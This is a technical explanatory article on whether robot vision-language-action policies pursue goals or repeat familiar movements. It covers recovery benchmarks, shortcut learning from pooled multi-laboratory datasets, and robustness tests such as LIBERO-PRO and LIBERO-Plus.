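Suppose an observer thinks a robot's policy is equally likely to be pursuing the cup or restarting a familiar movement. The robot misses the cup, which stays where it was, and repeats its usual grasp. A policy pursuing the cup might do this 90% of the time, and a policy that restarts a familiar movement 80%. The retry multiplies the odds of goal pursuit by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, which raises its probability from 50% to 53%. Further retries of the same kind add even less, because a policy that has restarted a movement once is likely to do so again in the same situation.

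Suppose someone puts a box in the way of the usual reach, and the arm goes around it and picks up the cup from the other side. No demonstration contains this movement. A goal-pursuing policy of limited skill might manage it 30% of the time, and the other policy perhaps 1% of the time by luck. The success therefore multiplies the odds of goal pursuit by 30 and, together with the earlier retry, raises its probability to 97%. If the arm had failed, the probability would have fallen only to 44%, because a clumsy goal-pursuing policy would usually fail too.

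The result depends heavily on the 1% chance that the policy would find the new route without pursuing the cup. A policy trained on many tasks may have learned to reach around boxes while putting away toys. If that raises the chance to 15%, the factor falls from 30 to 2, and the final probability is 69%. The same problem applies to the BEHAVIOR policy's use of its other arm, since it trained on 100 tasks that probably involved using either arm in many ordinary situations.

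Selecting the most impressive videos also distorts the calculation. In 500 trials, a policy with a 1% chance of finding a new route by luck would do so about five times, which is enough for a convincing figure in a paper, while a policy with a 30% chance would do so about 150 times. The observer therefore needs to know how often the robot took a new route across all trials where the usual one was blocked.

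### Tests that separate the explanations

To rule out copying, an engineer can remove from the training data every recovery from a chosen failure. The data should still include the individual movements that a recovery requires. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, reports that robots often closed the gripper on empty air and then got stuck. The training data contained almost no examples of reopening the gripper after closing it. A robot that has never learned to reopen its gripper will fail whether or not its policy is directed at the object.

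Moving the target after a missed grasp tests whether a policy is pursuing a goal or just restarting a movement. A policy that restarts a familiar reach will return to the old place, with some random variation. Only a policy that responds to the object will follow it. The move should be large enough that a small correction to the usual reach won't succeed, and experimenters should let the robot finish its current action chunk before judging its response. A policy could still have learned to follow the object by copying if its training data included retries at many different positions, so the test works best with recoveries removed from the data.

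A third test is what a policy does after it fails to grasp an object. In *FoRe*, Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe VLAs that missed the object and then carried the empty gripper towards the place where it belonged. They suspect that the policies use the arm's position to track progress. In successful demonstrations, an arm that has closed its gripper and risen from the table always holds the object, so the arm's position reliably indicates the next step. After a missed grasp, the position is the same but the object is still on the table. A policy pursuing a goal should go back for the object rather than finish the placing movement.

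Peng and colleagues train retries using a similar situation, which would also make a good test. In simulation, they put the robot's arm in a position from early in the carrying movement but leave the object where it was before the grasp. An engineer could compare this with a run that starts from the same arm position with the object in the gripper. A policy that pursues the outcome should go back for the object in the first case and carry on in the second. If it does the same thing in both, its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it has the object. The test is fair only if the sensors can detect the difference. With a suction gripper, the cameras may not show whether anything is attached.

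### Restarting a policy from its own mistake

These tests use failures that researchers design. For *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead collected failures that arose while policies controlled simulated robots, and tested whether the same or other policies could continue from there. Their benchmark has 2,000 scenarios, half in LIBERO and half in RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots. Each half has 800 for training and 200 for testing.

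All the RoboTwin scenarios come from failed runs of four VLAs. Three people watched each run and marked the point after which the policy did not recover. For LIBERO, the researchers also added random disturbances to the actions during the first 150 steps of some runs, and had operators steer the robot into rare kinds of failure. To recreate a scenario, a program resets the simulator and replays the recorded actions up to the marked point. The policy being tested then takes over with the original instruction and the full number of steps, but no history of the earlier actions.

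The researchers checked that the replay put the gripper and objects within 2 mm of their recorded positions. They also ran four policies five times each on every candidate scenario and kept the scenarios with 2 to 18 successes in the 20 trials. The overall recovery rates therefore describe moderately difficult situations and don't measure how often a policy recovers in ordinary use.

Success from the normal start predicted recovery poorly. In LIBERO, a VLA called UnifoLM completed 98.83% of ordinary runs but only 48.00% of the recovery scenarios, while π0.5 completed 94.17% and 64.40%. In a separate trial on 50 LIBERO scenarios, a person who took control at the marked point succeeded in 82%.

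The table compares the policy that caused a problem with other policies that started from the same point. It shows each policy's success rate on RoboTwin, in per cent. LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM are world-action models, which also learn from video.

| Policy that caused the problem | Scenarios | Same policy | Best other policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 24 | 17.78 | 58.06 (SmolVLA) |
| LingBot-VLA | 37 | 19.82 | 70.27 (LingBot-VA) |
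| SmolVLA | 83 | 17.27 | 61.45 (Fast-WAM) |
| π0.5 | 56 | 15.24 | 67.26 (X-VLA) |

Most of these situations were therefore recoverable. At least one of the six policies tested succeeded at least once in every RoboTwin scenario, so the task was still possible there after the original policies failed.

The gap between the last two columns comes partly from how Li and colleagues chose the scenarios. Suppose every policy recovers 90% of the time in half of all scenarios and 10% of the time in the other half, for an average of 50%, but each policy has a different set of weak scenarios. If researchers keep only the scenarios in which one policy failed, 90% of them will be among its weak ones. On a second try, that policy will succeed only 18% of the time, while the others will still average 50%. Picking the best of five other policies after seeing the results widens the gap further. The table therefore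 can't show that the policy that caused a problem is worse at recovery in general.

It is also weaker evidence about goals than it may seem. A policy could have the right goal and fail again because it still lacks the necessary skill. The policy that succeeds may just be continuing from a situation that resembles its training data. The original policies, which had just failed from these same points, sometimes succeeded on another try, but a new random sample of actions or the loss of their history could explain this.

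The scenarios closest to the empty-gripper test are those in which a robot had lost its grasp or other progress and needed to approach again. In these, π0.5 recovered 77.1% of the time in LIBERO but only 19.72% in RoboTwin. Each platform had fewer than 25 such scenarios, and the two versions of π0.5 had trained on different data. Still, a difference this large suggests that π0.5 does not have a general ability to go back for an object.

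Restarting π0.5 from 30 steps before the marked point, when less had gone wrong, raised its success in LIBERO from 64.4% to 74.0%. This fits the explanation that a policy succeeds once it is back in a familiar situation. The simulator also put the objects back where they had been, which a real robot can't do by retracing its movements.

### Where the persistence comes from

Some systems add a component that makes a robot try again after a failure, and their experiments can show how much of the improvement comes from that component. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) teaches diffusion policies to avoid their previous mistakes. After a failed attempt, a second network estimates how promising the situation was at each moment and picks out the action chunks after which the estimate fell most. The program samples alternatives to those chunks and trains the policy for ten steps to favour the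 most promising alternatives over the failed chunks. The arm then returns to its starting position, the objects stay where they are, and the policy tries again with random noise added to its actions.

The table shows average success rates in simulation, in per cent. The base policy had one attempt and the others up to five.

| Method | Six ManiSkill and RoboSuite tasks | Three RoboMimic tasks |
|---|---|---|
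| Base policy | 47.0 | 52.2 |
| Plain retries | 59.1 | 64.9 |
| FAR | 63.4 | 70.9 |

Retrying alone, without learning from failure, accounts for roughly 70% of FAR's gain. On three real tasks (closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and pouring tea), FAR succeeded 11.7 percentage points more often than the base policy. That is about seven more successes in 60 episodes, with FAR allowed up to three attempts per episode.

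Retrying did not help every policy. When pushing a cube with a tool, the base policy succeeded 36.0% of the time. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time, but plain retries raised success to only 37.3%. The policy was probably repeating its mistakes, although some starting positions may have been too hard and some failures may have left the cube out of reach. In a door-opening task, plain retries raised success from 46.7% to 80.7%.

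Learning to avoid past failures helped about as much as adding noise. Across six test settings, success averaged 68.3% with plain retries, 72.0% with only the noise, 72.8% with only the learning, and 74.9% with both. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Because the noise contains no information about the goal, the improvement from adding it supports the explanation that some retries succeed by chance.

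In all these experiments, the decision to try again came from outside the cloned policy. The simulator or a human observer flagged a failed attempt, and a program moved the arm back to the start. The learning step also relied on a network trained with task rewards, which cloning alone doesn't provide. Hao and colleagues tested a version that reacted as soon as its estimates fell during an attempt. The robot kept going back to earlier positions, which an observer might have taken for determination, but it made little progress, so this version averaged only 56.2%.

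FoRe uses a separate policy to retry the grasp when the gripper is empty. Peng and colleagues divide successful demonstrations into a grasping part and a carrying part and train a policy on each. To make the retry policy, they copy the grasping policy and improve the copy by reinforcement learning in simulated states that follow a missed grasp, with a reward if the object stays attached when the arm lifts it. They argue that this extra training is necessary because successful demonstrations contain few retries. During a task, a controller reads a force sensor. If the gripper should be holding something but the force is close to zero, the controller switches from the carrying policy to the retry policy.

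In simulated tasks with a suction gripper, FoRe raised the success rate of VLA-Adapter from 69.2% to 87.6% and that of π0.5 from 85.9% to 92.4%. On a real arm, it raised VLA-Adapter's rate from 26.7% to 51.7% and π0.5's from 48.3% to 70.0%.

Peng and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed to VLA-Adapter's gain in simulation. Splitting the policy in two and switching between the parts based on force brought success to 76.2% without any retries. Letting the controller restart the ordinary grasping policy after a failure raised success to 82.4%, and reinforcement learning added the last 5.2 points. The cloned policy could therefore often grasp the object on a second try, but only after the controller detected the failure and restarted it.

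The complete robot keeps trying to hold the object in roughly the sense that a thermostat keeps a room warm. One can describe the controller briefly either by the outcome it maintains or by its rule for switching policies. In the simulated training, the object always stayed in its original position after the missed grasp, so the retry policy could have learned to return to that position rather than to find the object. Moving the object just before a retry would test this.

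The team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge wrote a rule that opened the gripper whenever it was closed at a stage where it had never been closed in the training data. This roughly doubled success in selected tasks where missed grasps were common. After training on 50 tasks, the team's policy also opened the gripper without the rule, but this was rare and hardly changed the overall success rate.

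By contrast, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* reports that policies tried to recover more often as their training became more varied. Policies trained on a single task never tried, a policy trained on many tasks made tentative attempts, and the 2026 policy, trained on 100 tasks, made more attempts and could often continue the task afterwards. Here the retries seem to have come from the cloned policy itself. The paper suggests that training on more tasks gave it more actions and situations to draw on. That could help a policy pursue an outcome, but it would also make a failed state in one task more likely to resemble an ordinary state in another, from which the policy could simply carry on.

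## Does pooling data from many robots remove misleading cues?

Suppose one laboratory always films its cup against a white wall and another films its cup against a brown one. A policy trained on both laboratories' recordings can't use a white wall to find the cup. With enough laboratories, cameras and arms, one might hope that accidental cues would cancel out, leaving only what the recordings share: the arm goes to the object named in the instruction.

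Pooling data from different laboratories removes misleading cues if the laboratories record the same tasks. If one laboratory records only cups and another only spoons, and their walls are different colours, the policy can use wall colour to predict which object to reach for. Pooling creates this cue, because the wall colour never changes within either laboratory's own data.

### Open X-Embodiment and DROID

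The best-known pool is *Open X-Embodiment* (OXE, 2023). It contains more than a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot, and 21 institutions took part. It combines more than 60 separate datasets, according to *OXE-AugE* by Ji, Polavaram and colleagues. The laboratories collected these datasets independently, so arms, grippers, cameras, rooms and tasks tend to change together from one dataset to the next. DROID, by contrast, keeps the arm the same and varies the rooms, objects and tasks.

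The OXE project also trained models called RT-X on part of the pool. In 2023 it reported that data from other robots improved the performance of several robots, which was the early case for pooling. This result is evidence that skills carry over between robots, but it is less informative about misleading cues. A robot can get better at grasping while still relying on the look of its own laboratory, and a test in that laboratory wouldn't reveal this reliance.

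### How varied are the recordings?

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined 27 OXE datasets that other researchers had selected for quality and used to train OpenVLA and π0, among others. They passed the first camera image of each episode through two pretrained image networks, which turn an image into a list of numbers. After rescaling, each list is a point on a sphere, and similar images lie close together. The diversity of a dataset is

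diversity = 1 / E[exp(−t‖u − v‖²)],

where u and v are the points for two episodes picked at random, and t sets how close two images must be to count as alike. The exponential is 1 for identical images and nearly 0 for very different ones. If a dataset had ten clearly different scenes in equal numbers, with identical images within each scene, a random pair would match one time in ten and the diversity would be 10. The measure is therefore roughly a count of distinguishable scenes. *Disparity* uses the same formula with u and v from different datasets, so it is high when images from different laboratories rarely look alike.

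All 27 datasets were far less diverse than common collections of photographs and captioned images. Even DROID, which was designed to increase variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude.

Disparity depended on t, which sets how strictly similarity is judged. By a loose standard, the robot datasets were more alike than the photograph collections, since most show a tabletop indoors. By a strict standard, they were less alike, because few images from one laboratory had a close match in another. On a map that places similar images together, the robot datasets form separate clusters, while the photograph collections overlap. Xing and colleagues call this separation *fragmentation*.

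The instructions hardly overlap either. Most datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks in the pool, only 165 occur in more than one dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of datasets (3.7%) share any tasks. Differences in wording could account for some of this, because a program that compares text would count "pick up the cup" and "grasp the mug" as different tasks.

These figures mostly describe things that shouldn't affect the action, such as the background. Xing and colleagues could not measure how much object positions or ways of grasping varied. A dataset with one table and a cup in hundreds of places would show little variety by their measure, but it could still train a policy to respond to the cup's position.

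### How much does the camera give away?

Let u stand for whatever should determine the action, such as the requested object and its position, and let v stand for an irrelevant cue, such as the camera's viewpoint. Xing and colleagues divide the mutual information I(u, v), in bits, by the average of the two entropies:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

The result is 0 if the task and the viewpoint are unrelated, and 1 if each determines the other.

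Now combine two datasets of equal size that share no tasks and no viewpoints. The viewpoint reveals which dataset an episode came from, which is worth one bit of information about the task. If task and viewpoint are independent within each dataset, the viewpoint reveals nothing further, so I(u, v) = 1. The entropy of the task in the pool is the average of its entropies in the two datasets, plus one bit for the choice of dataset, and the same is true of the viewpoint. Substituting these gives

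Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂) is the sum of the entropies within the two datasets, in bits. If each laboratory records one task from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the viewpoint determines the task. If each records four equally common tasks from four equally common viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the normalised mutual information falls to 4/12, or one third.

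In the second case, the viewpoint still identifies the laboratory with certainty. But choosing among eight tasks now takes three bits, and the viewpoint supplies only one, so the policy has to get the other two from the instruction or the objects.

In the formula, variety in tasks and variety in viewpoints are interchangeable, which can be misleading. If each laboratory recorded a single task from 16 viewpoints, C would again be 8 and the result one third, but the viewpoint would still fully identify the task. Extra viewpoints could then help only by making the shortcut harder for a network to learn.

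Extending the calculation to more laboratories shows that accidental cues become more informative, rather than cancelling out, when the laboratories' datasets have nothing in common. Suppose there are 27 such datasets of equal size, each containing four tasks and four viewpoints. The viewpoint then reveals log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits, and the normalised figure is 0.70 instead of 0.33.

Overlap between datasets can weaken misleading cues, but a few shared episodes are not enough. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint, which falls as the datasets share more tasks and viewpoints. However, their proof in effect assumes that the shared tasks and viewpoints are equally common in both datasets. Suppose laboratory A films from the left 99% of the time and records cups 99% of the time, with the two choices independent, while laboratory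 B does the same with filming from the right and recording spoons. Both laboratories use every task and viewpoint, so the stated limit is zero, yet 98% of the episodes filmed from the left involve a cup.

The assumption that task and viewpoint are independent within each laboratory also fails in parts of OXE. In the Berkeley AutoLab UR5 dataset, people moving around changed the background over time, and the background changed when the task did. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. The lighting in Language Table changed occasionally, but this does no harm because the changes were unrelated to the task.

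A network could learn to use the instruction even when the viewpoint correlates perfectly with the action, since the instruction predicts the action too. Xing and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why it might rely on the viewpoint instead. At the start of training, the weight on each input grows in proportion to that input's covariance with the action. Doubling the distance between two laboratories' viewpoints, with everything else the same, roughly doubles that covariance, so the model begins to rely on the viewpoint sooner. In OXE, images differ a great deal between laboratories, while instructions are similar because most are about picking, placing, opening or closing things. This fits the tendency of trained policies to follow the image over the words, but the argument describes only the start of training in a linear model, so it remains a hypothesis for a large VLA.

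### Asked for a spoon, the robot takes a Coke can

Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on OXE in SIMPLER, a simulator that recreates scenes from two OXE datasets. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge dataset, all three policies consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in the dataset that Google recorded for its earlier model RT-1. Even after training on pooled data, the policies evidently followed some other cue instead of the instruction. The experiment doesn't identify that cue, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out which correlations policies trained on the whole of OXE exploit.

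To control the cue, the researchers built small pools of their own in LIBERO. The robot always had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the instruction said where the bowl started. Half of each pool paired one set of starting places with one range of camera angles, and the other half paired different places with a different range. The researchers then swapped the pairings, scored each rollout from video, and called the average the *shortcut score*. A rollout scored 1 if the robot clearly performed the task originally paired with the camera angle, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the requested task, whether or not it succeeded.

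They tested MiniVLA (a small VLA), π0, and Diffusion Policy, which received no instruction. Widening the range of angles within each half, or moving the two ranges closer together, lowered the shortcut score and raised success from zero in all three. The score fell before success rose, so the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned the right one. More starting places also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not Diffusion Policy.

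π0 had already trained on a large pool of robot data before the researchers fine-tuned it on these recordings, and it still learned the shortcut. Broad pretraining therefore doesn't protect a policy from a narrow set of demonstrations added later. The experiment can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose camera angles around the point where each policy switched from one behaviour to the other.

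Adding viewpoints can also make matters worse. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each of the ten tasks its own, MiniVLA's success with swapped pairings fell to zero. This is because each camera angle then identified its task completely, so the normalised mutual information in the formula was 1. With two fixed viewpoints that each covered five tasks, it was 0.46, and C was 4.64 bits.

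### A third object to connect two viewpoints

Xing and colleagues repeated the test with a real arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of it putting a snack bag there, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time, so only the instruction and the camera distinguished the tasks. After fine-tuning on these recordings, π0 often took the bag that had been paired with the camera view, regardless of the instruction.

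They then tried two remedies. The first was to record a third task, putting paper in a basket, from both viewpoints. They call this *bridging data* because it connects the two datasets. The second used an image-generating model, ZeroNVS, to redraw each image as it might have looked from the other camera, which required no new recordings.

| Data used to fine-tune π0 | Shortcut score | Success with swapped views |
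|---|---|---|
| Each bag from one viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Each condition had ten trials, so with two swapped pairings the success figures would correspond to 4, 15 and 11 out of 20. Each remedy probably helped, but the difference between 15 and 11 could easily be chance.

The bridging data weakened the correlation between camera and object but did not remove it, because the left camera still never filmed a demonstration with the snack bag as the target. If the arm performed the paper task 20 times in front of each camera, the normalised mutual information fell from 1 to 0.4. The camera no longer determined the action, so from either viewpoint the policy needed the instruction to choose between the paper and a bag. It could have fitted the data by using the instruction only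 for that choice and the camera to select the bag, but π0 apparently used the instruction for the bags as well.

Swapping objects between images is another way to connect datasets. Xing and colleagues recorded a banana only from the left, on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only from the right, without the cloth. A program then cut the target out of each image, filled in the background, pasted a different object in its place, and put the original object back elsewhere as a distractor. π0 had a shortcut score of 0.8 without these altered images and about 0.25 with them. The score also fell in SIMPLER, where it started at 1.0. The pasting was too imprecise to test whether the robot completed the task, so the researchers measured only the shortcut in this comparison.

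### Where variety has helped

Data from other robots may still be useful. Physical Intelligence published an ablation of π0.5, in which engineers left out parts of the training data to see what each contributed. The company tested the resulting models on in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases. The percentages are success rates.

| Training data | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
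| Everything | 83 | 94 |
| Without other kinds of robot | 67 | 49 |
| Without stationary robots in many other places | 57 | 31 |

Leaving out the recordings from many places, such as other people's homes, lowered performance by 26 percentage points in familiar cases and 63 in unfamiliar ones. The two drops would probably be closer in size if the missing data had mainly taught the robot to grasp better. The comparison is imperfect because each omission also made the training set smaller, and the figures are the company's own.

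Xing and colleagues cite π0.5 in support of their explanation, saying that its developers largely avoided OXE and instead fixed some factors, such as the set of tasks, while varying others. But π0.5 was also trained on data from other kinds of robot, taken from π0's training set, and its success in unfamiliar cases fell by almost half without that data. Pooled recordings can evidently help a lot when a policy also has data in which the surroundings vary and the tasks stay the same.

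How much each dataset contributes to the pool also matters. Re-Mix, a method by Hejna and colleagues, learns how often to draw on each dataset during training. According to Xing and colleagues, it improved performance by drawing less on fragmented datasets such as Cable Routing and more on relatively cohesive ones such as Toto. The link to fragmentation is Xing and colleagues' interpretation, because Re-Mix did not test for shortcuts.

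Ji and colleagues added variety to OXE by using a program to redraw existing episodes, replacing the original robot with nine others. This brought the collection to more than 4.4 million episodes, over three times its original size. Fine-tuning OpenVLA and π0 on the result improved success by 24–45% on four real-world tasks with combinations of arm and gripper that the models had not seen. Policies also did better on the original robots under changed conditions. These improvements would be expected from the mutual-information argument, because the look of the arm in the original pool identifies the laboratory and so narrows down the task. The arm is a much weaker cue to the task when the same scene appears with many different arms.

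Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, agree that visually uniform datasets encourage shortcuts, but argue that engineers who add synthetic images need to consider how faithful the images are as well as how varied. An image that shows the gripper a centimetre from where it really was, for instance, would pair the recorded action with the wrong scene.

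### Training a policy to disregard the camera

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes what the policy learns to predict, rather than relying on varied data alone. Its method, DILL, begins with two encoders that turn short video clips into lists of numbers. A program alters the clips by changing the viewpoint, background or camera settings, or by degrading the image. The *task encoder* learns to give similar numbers to two altered versions of the same clip. The *domain encoder* learns to give similar numbers to different clips with the same alteration. Training also penalizes overlap between the information in the two lists.

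The VLA then trains on ordinary demonstrations to predict both the demonstrator's actions and the task encoder's output for the next stretch of video. Predicting future images would not be enough, because those images also contain the background. The part of the network that chooses the action receives this prediction and a summary of the current image. Another penalty discourages the summary from containing what the domain encoder picks up. After training, the robot needs neither encoder.

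Kim and colleagues ran a version of Xing and colleagues' LIBERO test, with two groups of tasks filmed from opposite sides and then swapped.

| Training | Shortcut score | Success with swapped views |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 0.73 | 0 |
| Also predicting ordinary video features | 0.65 | 0 |
| Also predicting the task encoder's numbers | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Full DILL | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The policies in the middle two rows had the same design and were trained on the same altered clips. They differed only in what they predicted, so that difference accounts for nearly all of the fall in the shortcut score.

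LIBERO-Plus changes the camera, lighting, background or sensor noise in LIBERO tasks. DILL succeeded in 69.1% of these altered episodes on average, compared with 38.2% for a policy that cloned demonstrations from the same altered data. The two did about equally well in unchanged scenes (81.6% and 82.0%). Excluding the sensor noise tests, where the cloned policy succeeded in 6.3% of episodes, reduces the gap in altered scenes from 31 to 20 percentage points.

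OpenVLA-OFT averaged 57.7% in the same tests, but it did better than DILL with changed backgrounds (93.6% compared with 70.0%) and in unchanged scenes (95.3%). Its average fell below DILL's because it succeeded in only 10.4% of episodes when the camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT had not trained on DILL's altered data, which included changed viewpoints. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing visual details may somewhat reduce performance in familiar scenes, where those details help to predict the right action.

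The real-robot experiment paired target colours with viewpoints during training and then swapped them. The policy carried out the instruction in 29.7% of trials with ordinary cloning and in 80.2% with DILL, and its shortcut score fell from 47.2% to zero. A variant that predicted the task encoder's output for the present instead of the future did just as well (83.3%), so removing the shortcut did not depend on predicting the future. Predicting the future added about five points when the lighting, background or clutter changed, a gain no larger than the uncertainty in the figures.

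DILL reduces the need for new demonstrations, but someone still has to decide what is irrelevant and write a program that alters it. Kim and colleagues list several cues that their alterations don't change, including the layout of objects, the phrasing of instructions and the habits of particular demonstrators. For example, a cup that always stood at L in the recordings stays at L in every altered clip. A background that is irrelevant in one task can be part of another, so no single list of alterations suits every case.

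Two other recent methods direct a policy towards the relevant object. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) uses task-specific masks to guide the policy's attention during fine-tuning, and does not change how the policy runs on the robot. In *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) contrast action probabilities while the robot is working, so that the object has more influence on the choice of action. Like DILL, both methods depend on a prior judgement about which parts of the image matter.

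### Which kinds of variety help?

Variety in an irrelevant cue helps when it is independent of the task. A laboratory with ten tasks and ten camera positions should film every task from several positions, because if each task has its own position, the policy can use the position to identify the task. Independence is hard to maintain when recording takes weeks. Rooms get rearranged, lamps fail and operators finish one task before starting the next, so the background can change along with the task unless someone plans the recording to prevent it. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap* (2023) argued for studying the effects of such factors in simulation, where they are easier to change.

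When data comes from several laboratories, overlap between their tasks matters more than the number of laboratories. If twenty laboratories each recorded the same few tasks alongside their own, a policy trained on their data would have less opportunity to infer the task from the room than if they had no tasks in common. Xing and colleagues recommend deciding which factors need to vary and holding the rest constant. A factory that will always mount its camera in one place can leave it there throughout the recordings, but the resulting policy may fail if the camera ever moves.

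The cup's position also has to vary within each scene. If every laboratory puts its cup in its own usual spot, the pooled data contains cups in dozens of places, but a policy can still learn to recognise the room and reach for that room's spot. It would then fail when someone moved the cup, just as a policy trained in one laboratory would.

Pooling data doesn't remove misleading cues that are the same in every laboratory. For example, a closed gripper that has risen from the table is holding something in successful demonstrations from any laboratory. Adding another million successful episodes would strengthen this association in a policy, whereas a much smaller number of failed grasps would provide counterexamples.

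## How well do vision-language-action policies cope with changed scenes?

Researchers have tested VLAs in changed scenes hundreds of thousands of times, mostly in simulation. The same policy can score above 90% on one benchmark and close to zero on another built from the same tasks, so a score means little unless the reader knows what the benchmark's designers changed.

### Sorting the changes

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classifies changes to it by what they affect. A change is visual if it alters the first camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if a competent demonstrator would now have to move differently. A change can be more than one of these, which gives seven combinations, and the taxonomy sorts 22 kinds of change into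 them. A new tablecloth is purely visual. Moving the carrot is both visual and behavioural. Making the carrot heavier without changing its look is purely behavioural and, as with the stuck jar lids, the camera can't show the difference in advance.

The behavioural changes matter most for the question of goals. Suppose three skilful policies have learned from demonstrations in which the arm always started in the same pose and the cup always stood at location L. One replays the recorded movements, one uses the joint readings to steer the gripper to L, and one uses the camera to steer it to the cup.

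| Change | Replays the movements | Steers to L | Steers to the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tablecloth | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Camera turned | Succeeds | Succeeds | May fail |
| Arm starts 10 cm to the left | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Cup moved 20 cm from L | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

The policy that pursues the cup differs from both of the others only in the last row. Turning the camera disrupts that policy most, because a cup that hasn't moved now appears in a different part of the image. The third row assumes that each command moves the gripper by a specified amount. If commands gave positions in space instead, a replay would still work from a new starting pose. The taxonomy has no separate entry for starting pose, although a new one is among the hardest changes for current policies to handle.

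Gao and colleagues criticise evaluations that rebuild a scene from someone else's dataset and then alter it. The rebuilt scene rarely matches the original, so the test may include unintended changes.

### Why a high LIBERO score says little

The standard LIBERO benchmark has 40 simulated tasks in four groups of ten. Developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations of these tasks and then report how often it completes them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks. The instruction, objects, surroundings and rule for success stay the same, and the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to notice. A policy that steers to L would therefore do very well. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) makes the more general point that high success on familiar tasks does not establish that a policy can handle unfamiliar ones.

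Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on altered LIBERO tasks, running 50 episodes per task. They changed the objects' colour, texture and size, moved the objects, reworded the instructions, set new tasks and changed the surroundings. All three models had done well on the standard tasks, the best succeeding in over 90% of episodes, but their success rates fell sharply when the objects were moved. In LIBERO-Goal, one group of the tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes with moved objects, and OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

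OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 still sometimes succeeded when it had moved up to about 0.4 units.

The policies coped better with changes in an object's appearance, but Zhou and colleagues call this robustness illusory. Changing the color of a salad dressing bottle, for example, won't affect a policy whose actions don't depend on the bottle. When the researchers removed the bottle from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

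### Cameras and starting poses

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO tasks, applying seven kinds of change one at a time. The table gives the average drop in success across the ten policies, in percentage points, calculated from their individual results. The other columns show success rates in per cent.

| Change | Average drop | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
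| None | – | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Outside camera moved | 62.1 | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Arm starts in another pose | 60.1 | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Sensor noise | 39.8 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Objects added or moved | 29.7 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Instruction reworded | 25.3 | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Background | 23.1 | 78.5 | 92.4 |

Three of the ten policies are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, so that design has extra weight in the averages. The order of the rows also depends on how large Fei and colleagues made each change. There is no common scale for camera rotation and dimming, and a test with smaller rotations and darker rooms might have put lighting at the top.

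The drop in performance when objects are added or moved looks mild partly because it combines two changes. Fei and colleagues tested them separately and found that extra objects barely affected π0 and four other policies, while moving the target hurt much more. They conclude that the policies had learned the targets' positions more than their identities. Rewording the instruction has little effect partly because some of these policies hardly use it.

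Much of the sensitivity to the camera comes from relying on a single view. Moving the outside camera cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 16.8% when the policy used only that camera, and to 59.7% when it also had a wrist camera. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera but left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero.

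None of the three imaginary policies fits these results. A policy that replayed movements or steered to L by its joint readings would have been unaffected by changes to the camera, so the real policies must depend on the camera images. A policy that used those images to steer to the object should have succeeded from a new starting pose, yet π0 almost never did. This may be because the arm starts from much the same pose in every demonstration, so the joint readings and images in the altered episodes are unlike anything in the training data. A network can respond badly to unfamiliar input even if it is steering to the right target.

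### Faulty sensors and late commands

While LIBERO-PRO mostly changes what is on the table, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on faults in the robot's own equipment. It applies 22 kinds of disturbance to images, instructions, joint readings, commands and surroundings, each at three strengths. With 40 tasks and five repetitions, each policy is tested on 13,200 disturbed rollouts and 200 undisturbed ones, for a total of 93,800 rollouts across seven policies.

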